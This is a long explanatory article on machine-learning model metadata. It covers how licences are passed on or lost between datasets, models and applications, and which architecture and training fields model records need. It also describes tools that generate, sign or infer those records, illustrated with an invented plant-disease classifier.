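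These cases are good evidence that people who redistribute a model should take the licence conditions seriously, but weaker evidence that a licence label is worthless without the full text, because both defendants had broken the terms of software written by someone else. An owner who writes `license: apache-2.0` has named a well-known document and would probably struggle to sue a user who followed it. The user can also add the standard Apache text to their own copy.

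A missing copyright notice is harder to repair. The MIT text includes a line for the year and the owner, and a user who doesn't know the owner can't complete it. The uploader's account name may be the wrong one to use, because people also upload copies of other people's models.

The researchers say they aren't lawyers and don't decide whether any particular dataset's licence binds a model. They consider the rules for redistributing models fairly settled, but courts are still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted works without permission and whether the resulting weights count as a copy of those works.

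### Obligations that disappear along the chain

A publisher can include a complete licence file without having the right to grant that licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes Books3, a dataset that circulated with an MIT label and contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. The books' copyright owners had not given permission, so attaching the MIT text would not have made the licence valid.

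The July study compares the licence labels of the dataset, model and application in each of 232,270 chains, built in much the same way as those in the audit. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of these had no declared licence. In 88.8% of the chains where the dataset had no declared licence, the model had one. For example, Meta's image classifier `convnext-base-224` has an Apache-2.0 label, although its training dataset, ImageNet-1K, declares no licence on the Hub.

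The top tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the steps in which a licensed model follows an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K alone leads to 243 models and 1,709 applications, so a clear licence on one such dataset would help thousands of people.

The researchers then checked whether the licence type carried through to the application in the 87,639 chains where every part had a licence. Permissive licences did in 95.1% of cases, but every other type with obligations did in less than 7%. ShareAlike, for instance, was kept in 739 of 15,678 chains. Use-restricted licences were kept in 55.8% of cases from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% from model to application. Of 321 licensed applications that use the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 dropped its use-restricted label.

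There are three reasons not to read these figures as rates of lawbreaking:

- An application's label may cover only its own code. A developer can release code under MIT and tell users that the model it downloads has other terms.
- A ShareAlike condition on training texts binds the model's publisher only if copyright law treats the model as an adaptation of those texts.
- The study counts the label `other` as no licence. The leaf classifier's header, with `other` and a link to the research-only terms, would therefore count as unlicensed.

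Popular models also strongly affect percentages of chains. The MiniLM encoder declares 21 datasets, and 1,656 applications use it, so it could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Nine of those datasets have no licence and three have ShareAlike terms.

The 95.1% figure for permissive licences refers only to labels. It is less reassuring than it looks, because the February audit found that the notices that go with such labels seldom reach the application.

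Software could warn developers about lost licence obligations. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that has rules for almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. But such a program depends on the records, so it would find no conflict in a model whose record lists neither its parent model nor its data.

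### How licences change down a family tree

Licences also change between a base model and its descendants. In the family trees drawn by Laufer and colleagues, 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child pairs had different licences. When the researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits the changes, about 84% of changes went forwards in this order, compared with roughly half if the direction were random.

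Laufer and colleagues conclude that licences drift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones. In the ordering, the Gemma licence and two of the Llama licences come first, and Apache-2.0 and the GNU General Public License are among the last eight. The order doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because MIT comes before the Llama 3.3 licence, and the last eight also include a non-commercial licence and OpenRAIL. Still, the Gemma licence most often changes to Apache-2.0 or MIT, even though it required publishers to give every recipient of a derived model a copy of the agreement.

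The researchers suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain the pattern, for example if people copy the header from an earlier project.

A changed licence isn't necessarily a violation. The MIT licence, for example, lets people release modified versions under stricter terms. Ajibode and colleagues therefore checked whether the licences in a family line were compatible. They found 250 different sequences of licences among language models and judged 34.8% of them incompatible. The most common problem was a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use. One sequence can describe a single family line or thousands of them, so the share of models with a conflict could be much higher or lower.

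### The leaf classifier with an MIT label

If the laboratory had labelled its weights MIT instead of restricting them to research, the encoder would still be under Apache-2.0 and the photographs under CC BY-NC 4.0.

| Part | Its terms | Problem with the MIT label | Is the conflict clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's weights, now fine-tuned | Apache-2.0 | Users don't learn of the Apache conditions | Yes, but easy to fix |
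| Photographs stored with the model | CC BY-NC 4.0 | The label seems to allow people to sell them | Yes |
| Weights learned from the photographs | CC BY-NC 4.0 for the photographs | The label allows commercial use | No, it depends on unsettled law |

The Apache licence allows the laboratory to put its own changes under different terms, such as the MIT licence, if it includes the Apache text, keeps the encoder's notices and states that it changed the files. Some lawyers doubt that copyright protects weights at all, because software calculates them, but complying takes so little work that the laboratory has no reason to rely on this argument.

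If the repository contains any of the photographs, even as samples in the README, the laboratory must exclude them from the MIT licence, because the photographers own them and the laboratory can't grant rights it doesn't have. For the same reason, the student who quantises the research-only version of the classifier can't put the copy under the MIT licence.

It is harder to tell whether a seed company may use the weights commercially. The photographs' licence allowed the university to copy them for non-commercial research, so its training was probably lawful. Creative Commons explains that its conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission. If an exception covers the training, or the weights contain nothing that copyright protects, the non-commercial condition doesn't bind the seed company. Creative Commons also describes a cautious approach, in which no step from copying the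 data to sharing the trained model may be for commercial gain. Releasing the weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, is hard to reconcile with that approach.

Courts haven't settled the matter. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (Creative Commons, 2026) counted more than 50 lawsuits in the United States alone. In September 2026 an American appeals court upheld the decision against Ross Intelligence. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of Thomson Reuters' legal summaries and that fair use did not excuse Ross for training a rival product on them. The leaf classifier doesn't compete with photographs, which should help the laboratory, but the photographers could argue that they lose the chance to sell licences for training.

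In Britain, the High Court ruled in 2025 that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion are not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs and do not store one, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Getty has appealed. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* identifies the key question as whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If the Court of Appeal decides that it need not, a company that brings a model trained abroad into Britain may have to ask whether training the model there would have needed permission.

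Programmers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that models trained on their GitHub code produce similar code without the copyright notices. Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that an American appeals court rejected their claim under a law against removing notices. Their separate claim that the companies had breached open-source licences survived an early attempt to dismiss it, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v GitHub*.

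The seed company is in a worse position if it retrains the classifier on the same photographs, because it then copies them itself for a commercial purpose, which the photographs' licence doesn't allow. It needs the photographers' permission or a legal exception.

A publisher can act before the courts rule. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* describes a language model fine-tuned on 2,657 medical articles, of which 1,226 had restrictive terms or no stated licence. The author kept that model private and released another, fine-tuned only on the permissively licensed articles. This solution was incomplete because the released model started from weights trained on other medical abstracts, and the author hadn't checked each abstract's licence.

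The laboratory could do the same if enough of the photographers agreed to commercial use. Otherwise, its research-only terms are sensible, because the laboratory may not have commercial rights to grant the seed company.

### Steps for a publisher

1. Before training, save the licences of the base model and every dataset, with the versions they apply to. If one is missing, ask the owner or use something else.
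2. Choose terms for the weights, code and data separately, and check that none of them promises more than the material allows.
3. If the law is unclear, get written permission, train without the doubtful data or restrict the use of the weights.
4. Put the full licence text and a copyright notice in the repository. Add the base model's text and notices, and say what you changed.
5. Use the exact SPDX identifier in the header, or `other` with a name and a link. Fill in `base_model` and `datasets` so that users can check the licences behind yours.

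Stating a licence does not ensure that people follow it. If the laboratory needs to know who uses the weights, it can require people to sign an agreement before downloading them.

### Steps for a user

1. Find the licence for the weights of the exact version you want, and save a copy with the commit identifier.
2. Read the text and look for added clauses. If the text or the owner's name is missing, ask the publisher to add it.
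3. Follow the links to the base model and datasets and read their licences. Treat a missing licence or an undeclared dataset as an unanswered question.
4. Compare the terms with your plan. Testing a model privately, selling its predictions, distributing its weights and retraining it can require different permissions.
5. If a commercial plan depends on non-commercial data, get permission from the data's owners, choose another model or ask a lawyer about each country where you will sell. The model publisher's permission isn't enough if the publisher doesn't own the data.
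6. If you distribute the weights, include every licence text and notice that came with them.

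## Describing layers, loss function and optimiser

Once a user has permission to use a model, the technical fields help them get it to work. Most of these fields describe the network or its hyperparameters, the settings its developer chose for training. The table uses invented values for the leaf classifier.

| Field | Leaf classifier | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and connections | Convolutional encoder, then one dense layer | Rebuild the network and load the weights |
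| Width of the encoder's output | 768 | Attach a new final layer |
| Number format | 32 bits for each weight | Estimate memory |
| Loss function | Categorical cross-entropy | Guess the task, or continue the training |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.0001 | Repeat the training, or adapt it |
| Random seed | 42 | Repeat the same random choices |

The random seed is the starting value for the random number generator, which sets such things as the order of the training examples.

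### The last layer of the leaf classifier

The encoder turns each photograph into 768 numbers. The final layer has 12 neurons, one for each disease, and every neuron needs 768 weights and a bias:

$$768 \times 12 + 12 = 9{,}228$$

Suppose a student wants to recognise five bean diseases instead. She can keep the encoder and replace the final layer with a new one of 768 × 5 + 5 = 3,845 parameters. She can do this without knowing how the laboratory trained the original, but she needs to know the encoder's output width, 768, because a layer built for any other number of inputs won't fit.

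The optimiser affects how much memory her training takes. At 32-bit precision, a weight and its derivative take four bytes each, and Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, which take another eight bytes. If the encoder has 28 million parameters, running it takes 112 megabytes and training all of it with Adam takes 448 megabytes, plus memory for the activations in both cases. Training only the new final layer adds about 62 kilobytes to the memory for running the encoder.

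The loss function tells her something that the layers don't. With categorical cross-entropy, the software converts the 12 outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If $p$ is the probability of the correct disease, the loss for one photograph is

$$L = -\ln p$$

The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives the correct disease a probability of 0.9, and 2.48 if it gives all 12 diseases the same probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising one disease's probability lowers the total for the others. A reader can infer from this that the laboratory gave each training photograph one label. With binary cross-entropy, each output would be a separate yes-or-no answer, so the classifier could assign a leaf two diseases or none. The final layer would have 9,228 parameters with either loss.

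However, a classifier for 12 breeds of dog could have the same layer and loss as one for leaves, so a user needs the names of the 12 outputs to find out what the model classifies.

### Inferring the type from the layers

Nguyen and colleagues inferred each network's type in FAIRnets from its layers. A network with a convolutional layer counts as convolutional, one with a recurrent layer counts as recurrent, and any other counts as feed-forward by default. Of the 18,463 networks, 8,924 (48%) were classed as feed-forward, 6,667 (36%) as convolutional and 2,872 (16%) as recurrent. These numbers add up to the total, so each network has only one type. A video network with both convolutional and recurrent layers fits both types, and the paper doesn't explain which one it gets.

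The rule works badly for transformers, now the dominant design. A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which let each part of the input draw on the other parts, and dense layers. A typical transformer for text has no convolutional or recurrent layer, so FAIRnets would classify it as feed-forward. The label is defensible because data pass through the layers in one direction, but it would put a large language model in the same group as the toy network that sorts pictures of animals. This mattered less in June 2019, when the collection ends.

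Some newer networks would get a more misleading label. Many image transformers cut the picture into squares with a single convolutional layer, so they would be labelled convolutional. Mamba, a language model design that processes text with a recurrent state, would get the same label because of its layer `ssm_conv1d`. Layer names can also be misleading, because Hugging Face's Transformers library uses the name `Conv1D` for ordinary dense layers in the language model GPT-2.

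The library's name causes a similar problem. On the Hub, the tag `transformers` means that the Transformers library can load the model, and the library also supports Mamba and several convolutional networks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counts libraries rather than architectures when it lists `transformers` among the dominant entries on the Hub.

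It is safer to record the design's name, such as `gpt2` or `mamba`, and let software group designs into broader types, because a wrong grouping can then be corrected in one place in the catalogue.

### Inferring the purpose from the loss function

FAIRnets separates classification losses from regression losses partly to indicate what a network is for. This works for the leaf classifier and for a network that predicts a farm's yield in tonnes, which would normally have a regression loss such as the mean squared error.

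A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and is trained with cross-entropy loss, so the ontology would class it as a classifier with 50,257 categories. This is mathematically correct, but someone searching for a tool to classify documents would get thousands of text generators.

Most chat models also go through several stages of training. Their developers first train them on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and often on people's preferences or on rewards for correct solutions. Training on preferences or rewards usually has its own objective. A record with room for one loss function can't show this, and an entry of "cross-entropy" would be the same for a base model and the chat model made from it. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B are such a pair, and the records of eight models confused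 them.

The regression group is just as mixed. Developers use mean squared error to train both networks that forecast prices and networks that remove noise from photographs.

Better evidence of purpose is often available in `config.json`, a settings file that the Transformers library stores with a model. According to Hugging Face's *Configuration*, it can contain these fields:

- `architectures` names the version of the network, such as `GPT2LMHeadModel` for a model that generates text.
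- `problem_type` distinguishes regression, classification with one label and classification with several labels, so it also hints at the loss.
- `id2label` gives the name of each output.

For the leaf classifier, `id2label` would list the 12 diseases. But if the publisher doesn't supply names, the library fills in placeholders such as `LABEL_0`, and many publishers don't replace them.

### What model files already contain

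The Transformers library reads `config.json` to build an empty network before it loads the weights. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for a chatbot named rockchatbot, which has the GPT-2 design. Some of its lines are:

```
"architectures": ["GPT2LMHeadModel"],
"model_type": "gpt2",
"n_embd": 768,
"n_inner": null,
"n_layer": 12,
"n_positions": 1024,
"vocab_size": 50257
```

From these values, anyone who knows the design can calculate the number of parameters. The model stores a list of $d = 768$ numbers for each of $V = 50{,}257$ tokens and each of $n = 1{,}024$ positions in the text. Each of the $B = 12$ blocks has $4d^2$ weights for attention, $8d^2$ for its dense layers and $13d$ smaller items such as biases. A last step adds $2d$:

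$$d(V + n) + B(12d^2 + 13d) + 2d = 124{,}439{,}808$$

The calculation depends on knowing that `null` for `n_inner` means four times `n_embd`. The library defines that rule, so the record should include the library's version. The library's usual way of writing `config.json` also leaves out settings that have their default values, so a cataloguer can't treat a missing line as missing information.

The file also has a few training settings, but they are easy to misread. Rockchatbot's `initializer_range` of 0.02 describes how to choose random starting weights, but the `_name_or_path` entry suggests the model started from the weights of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small.

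Not every model has the file. Ajibode and colleagues found a usable one for 319,365 of 515,480 models with a stated task (61.9%). The share was 89% for language models, but only 366 of 71,427 computer vision models had one. The computer vision figure is surprisingly low, since every image classifier made with the Transformers library should have the file. The way the researchers collected or sorted the models may partly explain this.

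Another source is the weights file, which in the safetensors format begins with a header that lists the name, shape and number format of each block of numbers. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how a program can request the header alone. For the language model BLOOM, it gives about 176 billion numbers of two bytes each, so a user can see before downloading any of the model that it needs 352 gigabytes.

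The header of GPT-2 gives 137,022,720 numbers, about 12.6 million more than the formula. The difference comes entirely from 12 fixed tables of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, one for each block, which prevent the model from using later text and never change during training. A catalogue that copies the total into a field called "parameters" will overstate the model's size by about 10%.

GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the settings and weights in the same file. ggml's *gguf.md* requires the name of the architecture and, for most designs, the number of blocks and the length of the longest text the model trained on. It also has optional fields for the licence, datasets and base models. Readers should treat a missing value in a GGUF file as unknown, unlike a missing value in `config.json`.

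These fields help with the memory a language model needs while it writes, which weights alone don't show. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far. With $B$ blocks, $h$ sets of stored results in each block (`head_count_kv`), $k$ numbers in each set, $n$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number, the store takes

$$2Bhknb$$

bytes. For 32 blocks, 8 sets, 128 numbers, 32,768 tokens and two bytes, this is 4.3 gigabytes. That is slightly more than the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at four bits each. The tool *GGUF Parser* (2024) estimates memory use from the header of a file on a remote server.

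A program that opens a GGUF file must already have code to run the architecture named in the file. ONNX avoids this by storing the whole calculation as a graph of operations, with their settings and connections. This makes ONNX the most complete of these descriptions but the hardest to search, because the graph doesn't have to include a label such as "transformer".

| File | Layers | Connections | Loss function | Optimiser |
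|---|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Sizes and counts | Known from the design's name | A hint in `problem_type` | No |
| safetensors header | Names and shapes of the weights | No | No | No |
| GGUF header | Sizes and counts | Known from the design's name | No standard field | No standard field |
| ONNX graph | Yes | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Keras `.h5` file | Yes | Yes | Often | Often |

The ONNX specification covered only how to run a model until version 7 added an optional section for training. Publishers who share a model for others to run have little reason to fill in that section.

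All these files usually omit the learning-rate schedule (how the learning rate changes during training), the list of training stages and the random seed. A publisher can add them, since Safetensors has a `__metadata__` entry for any key-value pairs of text and GGUF lets communities define their own fields. But none of the three has an agreed name, so other people's software won't look for them.

### How often publishers state their training settings

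A record's author therefore has to take the training settings from the training script or its log. Mamirov and colleagues found that most model cards describe the architecture. Far fewer give training settings. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a manual check of 500 cards, in which about 59% gave no hyperparameters and about 85% left out the training process.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, found better reporting for fine-tuned language models. From the 5,000 most downloaded, they read the model cards of the top 100 and of 200 others chosen at random. Of the 198 random models with a card, 65% listed hyperparameters and 56% listed a seed. In the top group, the shares were only 34% and 22%.

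Most model cards that list hyperparameters do so because software fills them in automatically. The Transformers library has a training tool that writes a model card with the hyperparameters, seed and score of one run, and it produced 100 of the 198 cards. If all 100 list hyperparameters, only 29 of the other 98 cards do. In 84% of the cards that list a seed, the seed is 42, the tool's default.

Settings listed in a model card may still be missing from a machine-readable record. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in the hyperparameter field for 25.4% of the models and the training information field for none. These figures depend partly on what the tool can extract.

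### What it takes to repeat the training

*Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) calls a model reproducible if the same data, code, hyperparameters, hardware and software give comparable results. Checking this often means comparing one set of training runs with another.

Getting identical weights is much harder, partly because computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different graphics card or software version may add numbers in a different order, and training repeats such sums billions of times. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) sets the seed in three random number generators for its experiments, but still warns that other software versions or devices may not give identical results.

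Rounding also matters when running a finished model. Duarte and colleagues point out that changes in precision or in the order of operations can alter a model's outputs, sometimes substantially, even on the same hardware. They therefore accept small deviations in a single prediction if the results agree statistically over a large dataset.

People can often check a study without repeating the training. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, didn't fix the training seed, so nobody can recreate its weights exactly. But it released the weights, which are enough to reproduce every reported analysis. Training each version only once was a bigger problem than the missing seed, because it left no way to tell small differences between versions from chance.

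### How much the optimiser and the seed matter

*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares the two directly in one experiment. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter language model from scratch with four optimisers, using three seeds for each. The table shows the loss on text not used in training.

| Optimiser | Average loss | Standard deviation across seeds |
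|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | 3.300 | 0.006 |
| SF-NorMuon | 3.318 | 0.002 |
| AdamW | 3.350 | 0.003 |
| SF-AdamW | 3.400 | 0.003 |

The four ranked in the same order for every seed. The gap between the best and the worst corresponds to a perplexity of about 27 instead of 30. Someone repeating this training would therefore need to know the optimiser but could pick any seed. The researchers didn't repeat their larger runs, which took up to 120,000 steps, so the result may not hold for bigger models.

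Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can be far less predictable. Choi and colleagues trained nine language models to detect false answers to questions, using four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, changing only the seed between runs, for a total of 2,124 runs. The seed determined which examples they drew from a larger pool, the order of those examples and the starting values of new weights. A run failed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers, was below 0.70.

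With RoBERTa-large and 2,000 examples, most runs reached about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with results close to guessing. The average was 0.884, a score that almost no run had. Of the 27 combinations with an average of at least 0.70, 15 had more than one in ten of their runs fail.

The researchers then kept the optimiser settings for four models and changed the data. These are the failures with 500 examples:

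| Model | Questions (original task) | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

BERT-base never failed on the original task but failed in most runs on dialogue. Some of these failures may be due to the new tasks being harder, since the threshold stayed at 0.70. Either way, settings that worked for the publisher are only a starting point for someone with different data.

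For Mistral-7B, a second set of settings reduced the failures from 21% to 2%. The new settings included a smaller learning rate and longer training, but the researchers also changed the prompt and which weights they trained, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

None of the 300 models in the survey had a card with a training failure rate, and only three cards included results from more than one run. Choi and colleagues propose that publishers report the number of runs, the number of failures and the score that counts as a failure. If 22 runs all succeed, a reader can be 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10%, because a rate of 10% would produce 22 successes in a row less than 10% of the time. If five runs all succeed, the reader can be 90% confident only that the rate is at most 37%.

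Twenty-two runs are practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. A user can also guard against a failed run by training several times and checking each result. If one run in five fails, the chance that three runs all fail is 0.8%. The user should choose a model using one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

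The laboratory's entries could be:

```
architecture:
  encoder: encoder-lab/image-encoder
  encoder_output_width: 768
  final_layer: dense
  outputs: 12
input:
  size: [224, 224]
  pixel_values: 0 to 1
training_stages:
  - loss: categorical cross-entropy
    optimiser: Adam
    learning_rate: 0.0001
    schedule: linear decrease to zero
    batch_size: 64
    epochs: 20
    seed: 42
runs: 22
failed_runs: 0
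failure: validation accuracy below 0.85
```

The batch size is the number of photographs in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 12,000 photographs and a batch size of 64, 20 epochs take 3,760 steps. Someone who copied "20 epochs" but had only 1,000 photographs would train for 320 steps, which may be too few.

### Ranking the fields

The evidence supports different priorities for the three kinds of user, although the exact order is a matter of judgement.

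| Rank | Running | Adapting | Reproducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture | Architecture, with the output width | Training data and starting weights |
| 2 | Input preparation | Input preparation | Training stages, with the loss for each |
| 3 | Names of the outputs | Learning rate, schedule and number of steps | Optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size |
| 4 | Software version | Loss function | Software and hardware |
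| 5 | Number format and size | Optimiser | Random seed |

Input preparation ranks high because mistakes in it are hard to notice. If the leaf classifier needs pixel values from 0 to 1 and a program supplies 0 to 255, the classifier will still output a disease, but probably the wrong one. By contrast, a wrong architecture usually causes an error message as soon as the weights load. Duarte and colleagues also ask for an exact recipe for preparing the data, including the units.

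Someone who adapts the model can choose their own loss function, optimiser and seed, but the publisher's learning rate and number of steps save them some trial and error.

The seed is the least important field for reproduction because comparable results don't depend on using the same one. It matters more to a researcher who wants identical weights, but only if the software and hardware also match. When the training set is small, the number of failed runs is more useful than the seed, and a laboratory that keeps its training logs can report that number without extra work.

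## Filling in the record and checking it

Software can read some of the values in a model record from the model's files and repository, a training run can log others, and a person has to supply the rest.

| Source | Fields | Example from the leaf classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Files and repository | Hash, layer shapes, number format, repository dates, declared licence and parent | The hash of `model.safetensors` |
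| Training run | Loss function, optimiser, seed, end of training, software versions, hashes of the data and starting weights | Training ended on 16 March 2026 |
| A person | Intended and excluded uses, limitations, reasons for filtering the data, licence terms, length of support | Unsuitable for spraying decisions |

A field can move from one group to another. If nobody logs the learning rate during training, somebody has to remember it afterwards. Digital cameras usually store the date in each picture, so software could have found the exact date of the newest leaf photograph. If the laboratory deleted that information along with the farms' coordinates, somebody has to remember that the last pictures came in September 2021.

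### Generating a record from existing material

The simplest tools start from a model's page on the Hugging Face Hub. OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* takes the model's address, collects what it can from the model card, settings and other files, writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, and calculates a completeness score. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the tool's developers launched it at a security conference in 2025 and later gave it to OWASP for a wider community to maintain.

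Such a tool depends on what the publisher has written. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) tried a similar generator on 312 models. The generator retrieved the essential fields, but incomplete and inconsistent model cards limited what it could retrieve for the others.

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a record generator for companies that also have access to the training process. It copies settings and results from MLflow, a program that logs training runs, and has a language model write the prose fields from the code and README. If one source has no value for a field, the generator tries the next.

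Like SPDX, AIGen also records the declared licence and the concluded licence separately. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies after looking at the evidence. On the Hub, the leaf classifier's declared licence is `other`, but a careful reader would conclude that the research-only terms and the Apache License both apply. When the generator can't determine a licence, it enters `NoAssertion`.

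The researchers added MLflow to the training scripts of eight open-source projects, then tested AIGen on them. They rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as free of errors and another 32% as good, with minor omissions. The remaining 9%, or about 11 fields, lacked a lot of information or contained false statements. The settings and metrics from MLflow were consistently right, so most of the mistakes must have been in the prose, where the language model sometimes invented details or failed to keep track of the contents of a long file.

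The language model was small, with 8 billion parameters at reduced precision, and a stronger one would probably write better summaries. But Pepe and colleagues found that limitations often weren't in the project's files, and a stronger model wouldn't fix that. It couldn't report that the leaf classifier does badly on peppers, for example, if nobody had written that down.

### Signing a record during training

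A generated record is only as honest as the page behind it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that runs the training itself and signs a record of what happened:

1. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, but can't run any other code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and notes the settings and software.
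3. It calculates a SHA-256 hash of each input and output, including the data, both models and the logs.
4. It puts the hashes in a signed in-toto file. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps by which somebody made a piece of software.
5. It writes a CycloneDX bill of materials that refers to this file, and signs the bill too.

A digital signature is a value that the platform calculates from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. If the laboratory had trained its classifier this way, the seed company could hash the weights it downloaded and look for the same hash in the signed record. If somebody had replaced the photographs after training, the new collection's hash wouldn't match the one in the record.

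This is stronger evidence than an ordinary bill of materials. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX describe what a product contains, but not who or what made a particular change or whether a person reviewed it.

Producing the signed record took about 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The timing tests varied only the number of passes through the data, so they don't show how long the platform would need to hash several terabytes of text.

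The platform's main drawback is that it limits what developers can run. It handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, and a laboratory can't use its own training script there until the operators have vetted and added it. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept these limits because a developer who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the record.

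Some things remain outside what a signature can prove:

- **Whether a typed value is true.** The researchers suggest that fields for data licences and consent could become verifiable. A signature would show that somebody entered "consent obtained" and that nobody edited it later, but the farmers might still disagree.
- **Whether the data are any good.** The platform checks the structure of a dataset. If an attacker has planted mislabelled leaves in a correctly formatted collection, the platform will hash it, train on it and sign the result.
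- **What happened before and after.** The record covers only the training. It doesn't show how the laboratory filtered the photographs before uploading them, or how the model behaves in somebody's app.
- **Whether the signer was really the signer.** The prototype signs everything with one key, and a thief who had it could forge any record.

Sigstore, a signing service, reduces the last risk by using short-lived keys tied to identities people already have. It also enters each signature in a public log, which helps date the record. If the laboratory had logged its record in April 2026, nobody could later claim to have written it in 2024, although the dates inside it could still be wrong.

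Other systems rely on special hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues compare their platform with Atlas and Laminator, which use a protected area of the processor, and with AICert, which uses a security chip to tie the settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights. Users have to trust the hardware, but researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some protected processors. Most of the systems also write their results in their own formats, which other catalogues can't read.

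### Restoring missing metadata

It is too late to log anything for models that are already public, so Ajibode and colleagues try to recover missing values by comparing a model's settings file with those of other models. They call the method Semantic Fingerprinting, or SemFin.

SemFin uses the names of the settings in `config.json` and ignores their values. A setting called `quantization_config.bits` suggests a quantised model, and `problem_type` suggests a classifier. SemFin combines these names with the tags from the model's page, removes names that nearly every model has, and gives rare names more weight. It then uses a separate classifier for each missing field, trained on 298,527 language models and tested on 16,579 others.

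The table compares SemFin with the sibling method of Horwitz and colleagues, which assigns a model the most common value among its parent's other children. The sibling method gives no value when a model has no labelled siblings, so the table lists two scores for it.

| Field | SemFin | Siblings, no answer counted as wrong | Siblings, answered cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 97.7% | 81.9% | 98.2% |
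| Software library | 94.5% | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| Relation to parent | 83.2% | 56.7% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 54.4% | 65.3% |

The highest score, for model type, is the least useful because the type, such as `gpt2`, is normally already in `config.json`, where a cataloguer can read it. Siblings, when there are any, are just as reliable for the type and the library. SemFin does better on the task and the relation to the parent, and it always gives an answer.

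Its accuracy may be lower on poorly documented models. Every test model had values in all five fields. Only 82,892 of the 315,106 available models did, and their publishers were probably more careful than most. The correct answers for a model's relation to its parent also came partly from keywords in names and tags, and tags were among the inputs. The researchers removed exact matches, but related words could still have revealed the answer.

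A wrong licence is the most serious kind of error, and SemFin gets about one in four wrong. It does worse on rare licences, whose terms people most need to know. In an earlier round of tests, its accuracy was 79% over all models but 57% when each type of licence counted equally.

Ajibode and colleagues used SemFin to fill in missing labels, which more than quadrupled the number of family lines they could trace, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper's figure of 75.9% for this expansion is the new lines' share of the final total. But errors accumulate along a line. If SemFin predicted three relations in a row and its errors were independent, all three would be right only 58% of the time.

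Such guesses would be useful in the upload form, where the Hub could suggest "quantised" and let the publisher confirm it with one click. SemFin was developed on language models, so it would need new training to do this for the leaf classifier.

### A study of 97,940 records

In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues measured how complete automatically generated records are. They started with 2,942,466 models on the Hub, kept the 3.3% with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's generator on each, which produced 97,940 usable bills of materials. Of these, 84% describe text generators and about 1% describe image classifiers.

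The generator scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories. If a category has $n_i$ fields, of which $f_i$ have a value, and its weight is $W_i$, the score is

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{5} W_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

where $P$ is a penalty factor. Two or three missing fields that the tool regards as critical cost 10% of the total, and four or more cost 20%. Five or more missing fields from a less serious group, called important, cost 5%. A bill can incur both kinds of penalty.

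| Category | Weight | Average share filled in | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
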